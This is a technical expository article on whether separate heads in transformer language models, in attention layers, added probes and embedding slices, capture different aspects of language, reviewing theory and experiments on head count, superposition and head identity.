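# Multi-head projections of language model features: do separate heads capture different aspects of language?

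## What is a multi-head projection of a language model's features?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The network then revises these vectors in a series of layers. The vector it has computed for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state, usually written *h*. It has *d* entries, where *d* ranges from a few hundred in small models to thousands or tens of thousands in large ones.

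Almost all current language models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. Leaving aside some rescaling, a hidden state is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts have added up to that layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. By the middle of the network, the vector for "bank" may carry information about the word's grammatical role, the river or money mentioned earlier, and the formality of the passage, all mixed into the same *d*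 numbers.

A multi-head projection computes several shorter vectors from a language model's long feature vector, using separate learned weights for each. A common explanation is that each short vector, or head, captures a different aspect of language, such as syntax, topic or style. This is hard to check, partly because people use "head" for three different objects.

### Reading a vector through a matrix

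A projection multiplies the hidden state by a matrix: $z = Wh$. (Mathematicians use "projection" more strictly. In machine learning it covers any learned matrix of this sort.) Suppose the hidden state has only four entries, $h = (2, -1, 4, 3)$, and two heads apply these matrices:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

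The top row of $W_1$ adds the first and third entries of *h*, 2 + 4 = 6, and the bottom row adds the second and fourth, −1 + 3 = 2, so $z_1 = (6, 2)$. $W_2$ subtracts the third entry from the first, 2 − 4 = −2, and the fourth from the second, −1 − 3 = −4, so $z_2 = (-2, -4)$.

Both heads draw on all four entries of *h*, but the subspaces they read have no direction in common. The subspace that a matrix reads is the set of directions one can build by combining its rows, and any change to *h* at right angles to all of those rows leaves *z* unchanged. For example, adding (1, 0, −1, 0) to the hidden state gives (3, −1, 3, 3). The first head still outputs (6, 2), while the second head's output changes from (−2, −4) to (0, −4).

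In the example, the two subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, so the two outputs determine *h* completely (its first entry is (6 − 2)/2 = 2). Learned heads need not have these properties. If the top row of $W_2$ were replaced with the top row of $W_1$, the heads would share a direction. Both outputs would then include the sum of entries one and three, and the difference between those entries would be missing.

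With *K* heads, the formula is $z_k = W_k h$ for $k = 1, \dots, K$, and the system must then combine or compare the *K* outputs. It can concatenate them, which here gives (6, 2, −2, −4), or sum them, which gives (4, −2). It can also gate them by computing a weight for each head from the input and taking the weighted sum. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (5.2, 1.4), but on another text the second head might get the larger weight. Finally, it can keep the heads separate and compare two texts one head at a time, so that they may match on one head and differ on another. This last option is attractive for document search. *A Deep Dive into Multi-Head Attention and Multi-Aspect Embedding* (Teimouri, Kanerva and Ginter, 2025) describes one such method, Multi-Head RAG, which replaces the usual single vector per text with a "multi-aspect" embedding taken from a model's attention heads.

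### Attention heads

Attention heads sit inside every transformer layer, and they do more than project. For a token *t*, one head works like this:

1. It multiplies the hidden states by three matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$ for the token itself, and a key $k_s = W_K h_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V h_s$ for every token *s* it may draw on. Each of these has $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, far fewer than *d*.
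2. It scores each token *s* by comparing query with key: $q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ts}$ that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It takes the weighted average of the values: $r_t = \sum_s a_{ts} v_s$.
5. A fourth matrix stretches the result back to *d* entries, $W_O r_t$, and the layer adds this to the hidden state of token *t*.

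Step 2 divides by the square root of $d_{\text{head}}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where training barely changes the weights.

They also wrote the last step differently, concatenating the results $r_t$ of all the heads and multiplying the long vector by one big output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this is equivalent. If the big matrix is cut into one block per head, the product is the sum of each block times its own head's result. So each head makes its own addition to the hidden state in both versions.

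The same paper points out that, within a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves and where it is written. An attention head therefore has no single subspace, because it reads through three matrices and writes through a fourth. A head could use grammatical cues to find the subject of a verb and then copy the subject's meaning, so whether it counts as a "syntactic head" depends on which matrices are being considered.

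Designers usually choose head sizes that add up to the width of the hidden state in each layer. The original transformer had eight heads of size 64 for a width of 512, which keeps the total computation close to that of one full-width head. BERT-base, the smaller of the two main models in *BERT* (2018), has twelve heads of size 64 per layer and a width of 768. *Mistral 7B* (2023), by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, describes a model with 32 heads of size 128 per layer and a width of 4,096. Across all layers, BERT-base has 144 attention heads and Mistral 7B has 1,024.

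Those 1,024 heads are less separate than the ones in BERT, because Mistral 7B uses grouped-query attention. Text generation is slow partly because the model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory for every new token. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, sped this up by dividing the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. Ordinary multi-head attention has as many groups as heads, while an older scheme, multi-query attention, has only one group. They converted an existing model, T5-XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training it for another 5% of its original steps. The original model averaged 47.2 on summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks, at 1.51 seconds per sample. With eight groups it scored 47.1 in 0.28 seconds, and with a single group 46.6 in 0.24. So after a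 little further training, the model scored almost as well on these tasks without most of its separate key and value projections.

| Model | Width *d* | Query heads per layer | Key/value heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 512 | 8 of 64 | 8 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 12 of 64 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 4096 | 32 of 128 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3584 | 28 of 128 | 4 |

The Qwen figures come from *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025). Seven query heads share each value matrix in Qwen, and four do in Mistral 7B. Heads that share a value matrix read content from the same subspace, though they can differ in which tokens they attend to and where they write the result. A Mistral layer has 32 heads but only eight value matrices, so its heads cannot extract 32 different kinds of content from each token.

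### Added heads

Researchers also train heads of their own on top of a finished model, usually with the model frozen so that its weights stay fixed. A typical added head turns the hidden states of a whole text into one short vector:

$$o_k = \sum_t a_{kt} W_k h_t$$

Here $a_{kt}$ is the weight that head *k* puts on token *t*, and each head's weights sum to 1. A common way to compute them is to take the dot product of a learned vector for each head with every hidden state, then apply a softmax. For example, if $W_k$ is the first matrix above and a text has two tokens with hidden states (2, −1, 4, 3) and (0, 1, 2, −1), the projections are (6, 2) and (2, 0). With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the head outputs (5, 1.5). Attention probes, small classifiers that test what hidden states contain, pool tokens in much the same way.

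The idea predates the transformer. In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) used an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. They stacked its hidden states into a matrix *H*, computed a matrix *A* with one row of token weights per head, and used $M = AH$ as the sentence embedding. They expected each row of *M* to reflect one aspect of the sentence's meaning. Their heads had no $W_k$, so they could differ only in how they weighted the words. With $W_k$, two heads can put identical weights on the tokens and still read different directions.

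A model's attention heads are trained together with the rest of the model, and their output feeds into everything downstream. An added head is attached afterwards to a frozen model, and its output doesn't feed back into that model, though the subspace it reads may be very important to the model's computation.

### Slices

The third object called a multi-head projection is a block of consecutive coordinates from a finished embedding. An embedding of 4096 numbers can be cut into 32 blocks of 128, the same size as Mistral's attention heads, so the blocks could be mistaken for heads 1 to 32.

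Teimouri and colleagues studied SFR, an embedding model with Mistral's architecture, at three points: the outputs of the attention heads, the layer's attention output after the output matrix, and the finished embedding. They cut the vectors at the last two points into 32 slices each. Block 7 belongs to attention head 7 only at the first point, because the output matrix lets every head contribute to every coordinate. A feed-forward network then expands the vector to 14,336 numbers and shrinks it again. Teimouri and colleagues warn that the link between heads and final slices may not survive these steps, but they still call the slices heads. A slice is formally a projection (its matrix has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere), but its subspace was chosen by the people who cut the vector rather than learned in training.

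### More features than dimensions

In this field, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, commonly as a direction in the hidden state. A head with 128 dimensions is probably not limited to 128 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network fitted in extra features at oblique angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which activity in one feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours.

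*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known geometric bound: if far more than *m* directions share *m* dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. This minimum is 0.016 for a 4096-dimensional hidden state and 0.088 for a 128-dimensional head, so a head that kept every feature would blur them more. The paper also reports strong superposition in four families of open language models. These models must fit over fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap between tokens is unavoidable. For more abstract properties, such as tense or tone, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise without it. If it does hold, there is no reason to expect one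 aspect per head, since a head has room for many aspects and one aspect can be spread across several heads.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Different heads capture different aspects of language" can mean any of the following.

1. The heads differ. Their weights or outputs are not the same, which is already true of heads full of random numbers.
2. Each head specialises: it carries or affects one property clearly more than other properties, and more than other heads do.
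3. The specialisations match linguistic categories, such as tense, sentence structure, topic or style. A head could specialise in something for which no grammar has a name. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description".
4. The model uses them, so that its output depends on what the head carries. A probe (a small classifier) may find tense in a head even if nothing later in the network draws on it.

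In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues had already combined several of these claims. After looking at attention patterns in their translation models, they wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks" and that many seemed to behave in ways related to syntax and meaning. That one sentence covers difference, specialisation and linguistic categories, but not use, and it is based on some examples in an appendix.

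All four also assume that the head is a sensible unit to study, and recent work gives some reason to doubt this. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors in perpendicular subspaces, but the attention heads did not have to divide up the same way, because the task fixes only their total contribution. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of a language model into learned components. Most of the query and key components had nonzero weight in every head of the layer, and none was confined to a single head. The authors call this weak evidence that the computation spreads across heads, which seems right, since a nonzero weight may still have very little effect.

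## Why use several projections instead of one?

Eight heads of size 64 have as many weights as one head of size 512 and take about as much computation, so the split needs a justification other than efficiency. Researchers have proposed several, but most would apply equally well to strings of random symbols, which have no syntax, topic or style to divide among the heads.

### Attending to more than one thing at once

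Vaswani and colleagues argued that several heads let a model attend to information from "different representation subspaces at different positions", and that with a single head "averaging inhibits this". A head computes only one weighted average of the value vectors for each token. Suppose the token "chased" in "the dog chased the cat" needs information about both animals. A single head that puts half its weight on each noun produces the average of their value vectors. It would produce the same average for "the cat chased the dog", unless the hidden states of the nouns already marked which one is the subject. With two heads, one can attend to the subject and the other to the object, and their output matrices can write the results in different directions.

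In this example, separate heads help mainly because they attend to different positions. Both heads could apply the same value matrix to the nouns, so the argument from averaging gives no reason to expect heads to extract different kinds of content.

Vaswani and colleagues trained English-to-German translation models with between 1 and 32 heads per layer, shrinking the heads as they added more to keep computation constant. They scored the models on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of the translation (lower is better), and BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a human translation (higher is better).

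| Heads per layer | Head size | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

Going from one head to eight raised the BLEU score by 0.9, and two thirds of that gain came from going from one head to four. For comparison, removing two of the model's six layers lowered the score by 0.5. The paper gives one score per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

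This experiment does not test the explanation, because it measured translation quality and not whether the heads in the better models read different subspaces or whether averaging held back the single-head model. The single-head model also had six layers, so it could attend to different positions in different layers. *Multi-head or Single-head?* (2021) found that deep transformers with one head per layer also attend to multiple positions, and that they outperform shallower ones with many heads. The paper suggests that the main advantage of multiple heads is stable training, because a multi-head network needs fewer layers to cover the same number of positions. It adds that newer training techniques have largely removed the instability of training deep networks.

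The averaging argument also has a formal version, from Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*. They study a single transformer layer on tasks whose answer depends on *D* separate searches through a sequence. Their simplest example is to add the largest and smallest numbers in a list, which takes two searches. With *D* heads, each can handle one search, and a head size of 2 is enough. The number of parameters needed to reach an error of ε then grows like $1/\varepsilon^{\gamma}$, where γ does not depend on the length of the sequence. With only *s* heads, fewer than *D*, some searches have to share a head. Different sequences then look almost the same after attention, and the feed-forward network has to tell them apart. In this case the parameter count grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{k}$, with

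$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1$$

where *T* is the length of the sequence and *n* is the head size. For two searches through 1,000 numbers, a single head of size 2 gives *k* = 61, so halving the permitted error multiplies this minimum by 2<sup>61</sup>. But for a single head of size 512, *k* is negative until the sequence passes about 2,000 numbers, and a negative *k* puts no real limit on anything. The theorem is a strong argument for several small heads over one small head. It is a much weaker argument for cutting up one large head, which is the choice that designers face. Yu and colleagues also prove that a single head can do the job if it is large enough to hold the entire sequence, leaving all the work to the feed-forward network.

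Some tasks need many heads even though there are no separate items to look up. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, study a single attention layer that reads a string of *n* bits, followed by a linear readout. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd takes exactly *n* heads. The argument runs as follows:

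1. Because of the softmax, each head contributes a fraction whose top and bottom are both linear functions of the bits.
2. Adding up *H* such fractions and multiplying out the denominators, which are always positive, leaves a polynomial of degree at most *H* with the same sign.
3. A polynomial whose sign tracks odd and even counts must have degree *n*, so *H* must be at least *n*.

If a yes-or-no question depends only on how many ones are in an *n*-bit input, the number of heads it needs is the number of times the answer changes as the count of ones rises from 0 to *n*. For a majority vote, the answer changes once, so one head is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived these theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

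The question came from a small transformer trained on modular addition. A probe could barely distinguish odd from even using any single head's output, but could do so almost perfectly using all the outputs together. The theorem explains why. In this setting, one head can only separate inputs with a weighted sum and a threshold, so a layer can represent a property that none of its heads represents.

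### Storing more relations with less interference

GPT-3 has 96 attention heads in each layer, but a token seems unlikely to need to attend to 96 different things at once. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) offers an explanation for using multiple heads that holds even if each token needs to attend to only one thing.

Adler's task, relational graph recognition, starts with *m* items, analogous to the tokens in a vocabulary, and a fixed list of *m′* directed relations between them, such as "France → Paris". The layer has to store this list in its query and key matrices. Given a context containing some of the items, it must then find which of each item's related items are also present. Each head scores every pair by comparing query with key, and the layer reports a relation if the highest score from any head passes a threshold. Taking the highest score matters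 because adding the heads' scores would make them equivalent to one wide head.

The resource to economise on is the total key dimension $D_K$, which multiplies the number of heads, *h*, by the length of each head's keys, $d_k$. One head of size 512 and eight heads of size 64 both have a $D_K$ of 512. A counting argument gives the minimum. If hidden states have $d_{\text{model}}$ entries, the query and key matrices contain $2\,d_{\text{model}}D_K$ numbers between them. If each number carries a few bits, the matrices can only encode so many different lists of relations, and they must be able to encode every list of length *m′*. It follows that $D_K$ must be at least proportional to

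$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

The required key dimension grows with the number of relations and shrinks as the hidden state gets wider. This minimum applies however the dimensions are divided among heads.

The benefit of dividing them comes from interference. When there are more items than dimensions, the items' vectors must overlap, as in superposition. Adler considers the case where each item has exactly one target and each target belongs to exactly one item, and builds the heads like this:

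1. Every target gets a random signature, a string of $d_k$ plus and minus ones. If an item's query carries the signature of its target, the match scores $d_k$, while a wrong target typically scores around $\sqrt{d_k}$.
2. Because the item vectors overlap, a head cannot cleanly recover which item it has been given. It gets the right identity plus a little leakage from the others.
3. The leakage adds up over all the items the head is responsible for. With *B* items, the noise is about $(B/d_{\text{model}})\sqrt{d_k \log m}$, against a signal of $d_k$.

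For the signal to win, $d_k$ must be of the order of $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$. A single head is responsible for all *m* items. With *h* heads, each is responsible for *m/h* of them, and the total comes to

$$D_K \approx h\left(\frac{m}{h\,d_{\text{model}}}\right)^2 \log m = \frac{1}{h}\left(\frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\right)^2 \log m$$

Doubling the number of heads halves the total key dimension. This reduction stops at about $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads, because even a head without leakage needs around $\log m$ dimensions to distinguish the signatures. For 4,096 items in 512 dimensions, the limit is eight heads, which together need about an eighth of the key dimension that a single head would need. Adler notes that the single-head figure applies to this way of building heads, and that another single-head design might need less.

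Each head in this construction specialises in its own block of items, but Adler chooses the blocks arbitrarily, by cutting the list into equal parts. Grouping the items by linguistic category would also work if the groups were small enough. The theory therefore explains why using several heads can help, whether or not they capture different aspects of language.

Adler also trained query and key matrices on random pairings of 64 to 512 items, stored in 16 to 64 dimensions. The smallest key dimension that solved the task closely followed the predicted formula, and the best number of heads rose with $m/d_{\text{model}}$. At that size, each head had only 5 to 24 dimensions. The advantage of multiple heads remained when Adler added a softmax. In a version that also had to retrieve a value, the advantage was large for 64 items in 16 dimensions but much smaller in 32 dimensions, where one head sometimes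 beat sixteen. This fits the theory, since less crowded vectors should interfere less.

The most realistic test used a full transformer layer and the token vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The layer had to memorise a random successor for each of 6,144 common tokens, find the successor of a given token in a prompt of 16 pairs, and output that successor's partner. Adler summed the two vectors of each pair into a single position, so the layer never had to attend to two positions at once. Several heads beat one at every total key dimension tested. With 512 dimensions, the better multi-head models reached near-perfect accuracy, while the single-head runs either failed completely or stayed at around 81%.

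Limited capacity alone does not easily explain the complete failures. They appeared only once the total key dimension had reached 256, and adding capacity should not make a capacity problem worse. They look more like a training problem, and *Multi-head or Single-head?* ranks easier training first among the benefits of multiple heads. Adler's experiment probably combines capacity and training effects, but it does show that multiple heads can help a great deal when the relations are random pairings with no linguistic content.

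It is less clear whether trained language models are short of this kind of capacity. Adler attributes the drop in quality from sharing keys among heads to a loss of capacity. But T5-XXL performed almost as well when grouped-query attention cut it to eight key heads per layer, so that model seems to have had plenty of spare capacity.

### When heads become too small

If the total size of the heads is fixed, adding heads makes each one smaller, which can limit the attention patterns it can produce. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) explains this limit through the table of attention scores. For a text of *n* tokens, a head computes an *n*-by-*n* table. Every entry is a dot product of two vectors of length $d_k$, so the table has rank at most $d_k$, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most $d_k$ basic rows. The paper proves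 that a head with $d_k$ at least *n* can produce any pattern of positive attention weights, as long as the token vectors are linearly independent. Smaller heads cannot produce some patterns. In the paper's extreme example, a head of size 1 reads two tokens whose hidden states are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the projection weights are, so both its scores are 0 and it has to split its attention equally.

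BERT-large has a width of 1,024 and did most of its training on sequences of 128 tokens, so with more than eight heads per layer, each head's width is smaller than the sequence length. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained it with 8, 16 and 32 heads. Its F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, fell from 90.89 to 90.61 to 90.45, and its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 85.0 to 84.5 to 84.4. Both scores drop beyond eight heads, as the theorem would predict, but only slightly.

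They then fixed the head size at 128 in a model half as wide. Increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 now raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.95, but it also raised the number of parameters from 168 to 319 million, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of heads from the effect of size. More convincingly, the narrower models with fixed-size heads also did better than standard models with the same number of parameters.

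Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommend a head size equal to the sequence length, while Adler's heads did well with a couple of dozen dimensions or fewer. This apparent conflict arises because the two results concern different tasks. Bhojanapalli's theorem is about producing every possible pattern, whereas Adler's heads only have to pick out one correct target. Real language presumably needs something in between. Designers have not followed the sequence-length rule anyway. Mistral 7B, for example, uses heads of size 128 on texts of thousands of tokens.

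In their 2017 translation experiments, Vaswani and colleagues kept eight heads and shrank only the queries and keys, from 64 dimensions to 16. BLEU fell from 25.8 to 25.1. Shrinking them lowers the rank of each head's score table, but it also cuts the total key dimension from 512 to 128, so either change could explain the drop.

### Pooling the features of a frozen model

Added heads face a different problem. They pool the tokens of a whole text, and someone has to decide which tokens count. The simplest options are to average all the hidden states (mean pooling) or to use only the last one. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried learning the weights instead, with attention probes. The token weights $a_{kt}$ come from a learned scoring vector for each head, as in other added heads, with a learned adjustment for position. The output is a score for each class:

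$$\text{scores} = \sum_k \sum_t a_{kt}\, V_k h_t$$

Here $V_k$ is a matrix with one row per class. Several heads make the pooling more flexible because a single set of weights cannot be both spread evenly and concentrated. For example, to recognise a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules), one head could average over the whole prompt while another put most of its weight on a single suspicious phrase.

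EleutherAI trained attention probes on hidden states from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, two small language models from Google. The tasks included classifying news articles, banking queries, product reviews and jailbreak prompts. Probes with one head had mixed results against mean pooling, while probes with eight heads were mostly better than it. Two heads usually beat one, and eight usually beat two. On a second collection of datasets, where last-token probes worked better than mean pooling, probes with eight heads were not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token, so the shortfall there must come from training or overfitting.

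Unless the gain from extra heads is a by-product of training, the heads must weight the tokens differently. If they all weighted the tokens identically, their matrices $V_k$ would add up to a single matrix, and the probe would be no more expressive than one with a single head. This supports the claim that heads differ, which is the weakest of the four claims.

EleutherAI also measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly over the text. Entropy generally rose with the number of heads, although one might expect it to fall if each new head specialized in one narrow kind of evidence. However, the learned scoring vectors start training at zero, which makes the weights flat apart from the position adjustment. Each head may have moved less from this starting point when eight heads contributed to the output. Entropy also doesn't show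 which words a head attends to. EleutherAI published examples of that only for single-head probes, one of which attended to gender-related words in short biographies.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pools hidden states over layers as well as tokens. Companies often run a separate model to screen prompts for harmful content. The paper replaces that model with a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the model already answering the prompt. The classifier first condenses the tokens within each layer into one vector, then condenses the layers. The paper compares three ways of doing this on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. The first is plain pooling, by mean or maximum. The second is a scoring gate, which learns one set of weights over the tokens and is close to a single attention head without a projection. The third is full multi-head attention, in which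 tokens also exchange information before pooling.

| Method | Added weights | ToxicChat (F1) | WildGuardMix (F1) | Emotion (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | under 0.02 million | 73.5 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Scoring gate | 0.1 million | 80.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

ToxicChat and WildGuardMix test for harmful content, and Emotion tests for the feeling a text expresses. The ranking on ToxicChat was the same with two larger models. Learned weights clearly help, but multi-head attention differs from the gate in several ways. It has about 350 times as many weights, compares tokens with each other, and projects them into smaller vectors. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because the multi-head probe's F1 score on ToxicChat stayed between 82.8 and 84.5, with no clear trend, when its size was varied between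 18 and 283 million weights.

Meyoyan and Del Corro tuned the number of heads along with learning rate and batch size, trying 4, 8 and 16. Their best ToxicChat probe shrinks each hidden state from 3,072 numbers to 96 before dividing it among at least 4 heads, so each head has at most 24 dimensions. They found that the scoring gate relies on a broad range of later layers for toxic prompts, but they did not examine the heads of the multi-head version separately.

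### How the "different aspects" explanation spreads

Other papers state what their heads do without testing it. *Trace Is in Sentences* (Mu, Lei and Li, 2025) presents a detector for ChatGPT-written text. The detector turns each sentence into a vector using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, then relates the sentences with three layers of multi-head attention. According to the paper, "each head models a distinct type of relationship", such as juxtaposition, continuity or transition.

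The training procedure does not explicitly encourage the heads to specialize in different types of relation. The detector learns from labels that mark a text as human or machine-written, with extra terms to make it less sensitive to synonyms and changes of topic. No labels mark juxtaposition or transition, and there is no penalty for two heads that do the same thing. The detector reaches 98.36% accuracy on altered English texts, against 94.05% for a RoBERTa model trained on similar alterations. But the paper does not compare it with a single-head version or test whether any head responds to one type of relation more than another.

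*Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (Mehta, 2025) derives the form of attention from counts of which words occur together. It describes each head as specialising in a pattern such as syntactic dependency, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), topical cohesion or discourse linkage. The derivation requires only that the heads have different matrices. Mehta adds the linguistic labels without testing them on a trained model.

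Teaching material and method descriptions also turn the original 2017 argument about subspaces and positions into a claim about grammar and meaning, without new evidence. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the heads to experts reading the same text, one for grammatical relations, one for reference and one for related meanings. *KurdSTS* (2025), a paper on measuring the similarity of Kurdish sentences, stays closer to the 2017 wording and mentions different representation subspaces, but then credits them with a better grasp of "intricate linguistic trends".

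High accuracy does not show that separate heads capture different aspects of language. If Mu and colleagues had also trained their detector with a single head and it had done worse, the reason could have been that multiple heads model different relations between sentences. But it could also have been that a single head blurred several sentences together, that overlapping sentence vectors interfered with each other, or that the single-head network was harder to train. The 2017 translation scores, which rose and then fell as heads were added, are also inconclusive, because reduced interference could explain the rise and a low-rank bottleneck could explain the fall. Adler's random pairings show that heads can be useful even when there are no linguistic aspects to divide. A language model, though, trains on text full of grammatical and topical patterns, so its heads might still specialize in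 different ones.

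## When does dividing a representation into heads mean anything?

A head can meaningfully specialise in syntax or topic only if the system's behaviour depends on which head holds which information. In the simplest design, the system behaves the same however the information is divided among the heads.

### Linear heads amount to one matrix

Suppose a system concatenates its heads and feeds them to a linear layer. If the layer's matrix is cut into one block $A_k$ per head, the output is

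$$y = \sum_k A_k W_k h = AWh$$

where *W* is all the $W_k$ stacked on top of each other and *A* is all the $A_k$ side by side. However many heads there are, the system applies a single matrix, *AW*. Now take any invertible matrix *M* of the right size, and replace *W* with *MW* and *A* with $AM^{-1}$:

$$(AM^{-1})(MW)h = AWh$$

The output is the same for every input, but each head now contains a mixture of what all the heads contained before.

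For example, let head 1 read grammatical number (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) and head 2 read tense (+1 for present, −1 for past). For the verb "were", the heads give 1 and −1. If the output weights are 2 and 3, the output is 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −1. Now apply

$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The heads now read (1 − 1)/√2 = 0 and (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.414. This *M* is its own inverse, so the output weights become (2 + 3)/√2 = 3.536 and (2 − 3)/√2 = −0.707. The output is 3.536 × 0 − 0.707 × 1.414 = −1, as before.

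The two versions always behave identically, but probing them gives very different results. If all four combinations of number and tense are equally common, a probe on the original head 1 predicts number perfectly and tense at chance. After the change, head 1 is 1.414 for plural present, −1.414 for singular past and 0 for the other two combinations, so the best probe predicts each property with 75% accuracy. Only the original version therefore seems to have a number head.

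Ordinary training gives no reason to expect the tidier version. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, is the same for both versions, because the squared output weights add up to 13 in each and the squared reading weights to 2. If the starting weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, plain gradient descent is equally likely to produce either version.

*M* redistributes information among the heads without changing the subspace they read jointly. Within that subspace, a suitable *M* can make head 1 read any subspace of its own size. The same equivalence is why, as Adler notes, several heads have an advantage over one only with a nonlinearity.

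### What gives a head an identity

Mixing across heads changes the output once the system treats each head separately in some nonlinear way, or judges each head on its own.

| What each head has to itself | What becomes fixed | What stays arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (concatenation, then a linear layer) | The sum of all the $A_k W_k$ | Any invertible mixing across heads |
| A softmax over tokens | Each head's query-key product and value-output product | The order of the heads, and the coordinates inside each one |
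| A loss | Each head's own $A_k W_k$, as far as the loss depends on it | The coordinates inside each head, and any content its loss ignores |
| Normalisation to length 1 | Each head's subspace, and angles within it | Rotations and overall scale inside each head |
| A dot-product search | Every similarity score within each head | Rotations inside each head |

These entries describe the typical case. Two heads with identical weights, for instance, can always trade content.

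A nonlinearity has to act on the head as a whole to have this effect. ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with 0, acts on one coordinate at a time. In the example, it turns the original readings (1, −1) into (1, 0), for an output of 2, but leaves the mixed readings (0, 1.414) unchanged, for an output of −1, so the two versions are no longer equivalent. However, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that the coordinates can still be reordered freely, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. If each head has 64 coordinates, one from head 1 can swap places with one from head 2 without changing the output. ReLU therefore makes the choice of individual coordinates matter, but not their grouping into heads.

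Dividing each head's vector by its length makes the grouping of coordinates into heads matter, because the length depends on all the coordinates in that head. Rotating the vector within the head doesn't change its length, but mixing in coordinates from another head generally does.

### Attention heads are separable

In an attention layer, the softmax gives each head its own set of token weights. Suppose one head attends to the subject of a verb and another to the object. If someone moved part of the first head's value and output matrices into the second head, that part would pick up information about the object instead of the subject. The rest of the layer could not correct this for every text, because the two sets of weights vary differently from text to text.

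Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved a general version. Suppose two attention layers give the same output for every possible input. Then they have the same heads, possibly in a different order, in the following sense:

1. Each pair of matching heads has the same query-key product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines the attention scores.
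2. Each pair also has the same value-output product, $W_O W_V$, which determines what a head adds to the hidden state when it attends to a token.
3. The four matrices themselves may differ. One can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix *N* and $W_O$ by its inverse, since $W_O N^{-1} N W_V = W_O W_V$, and do something similar with the queries and keys.

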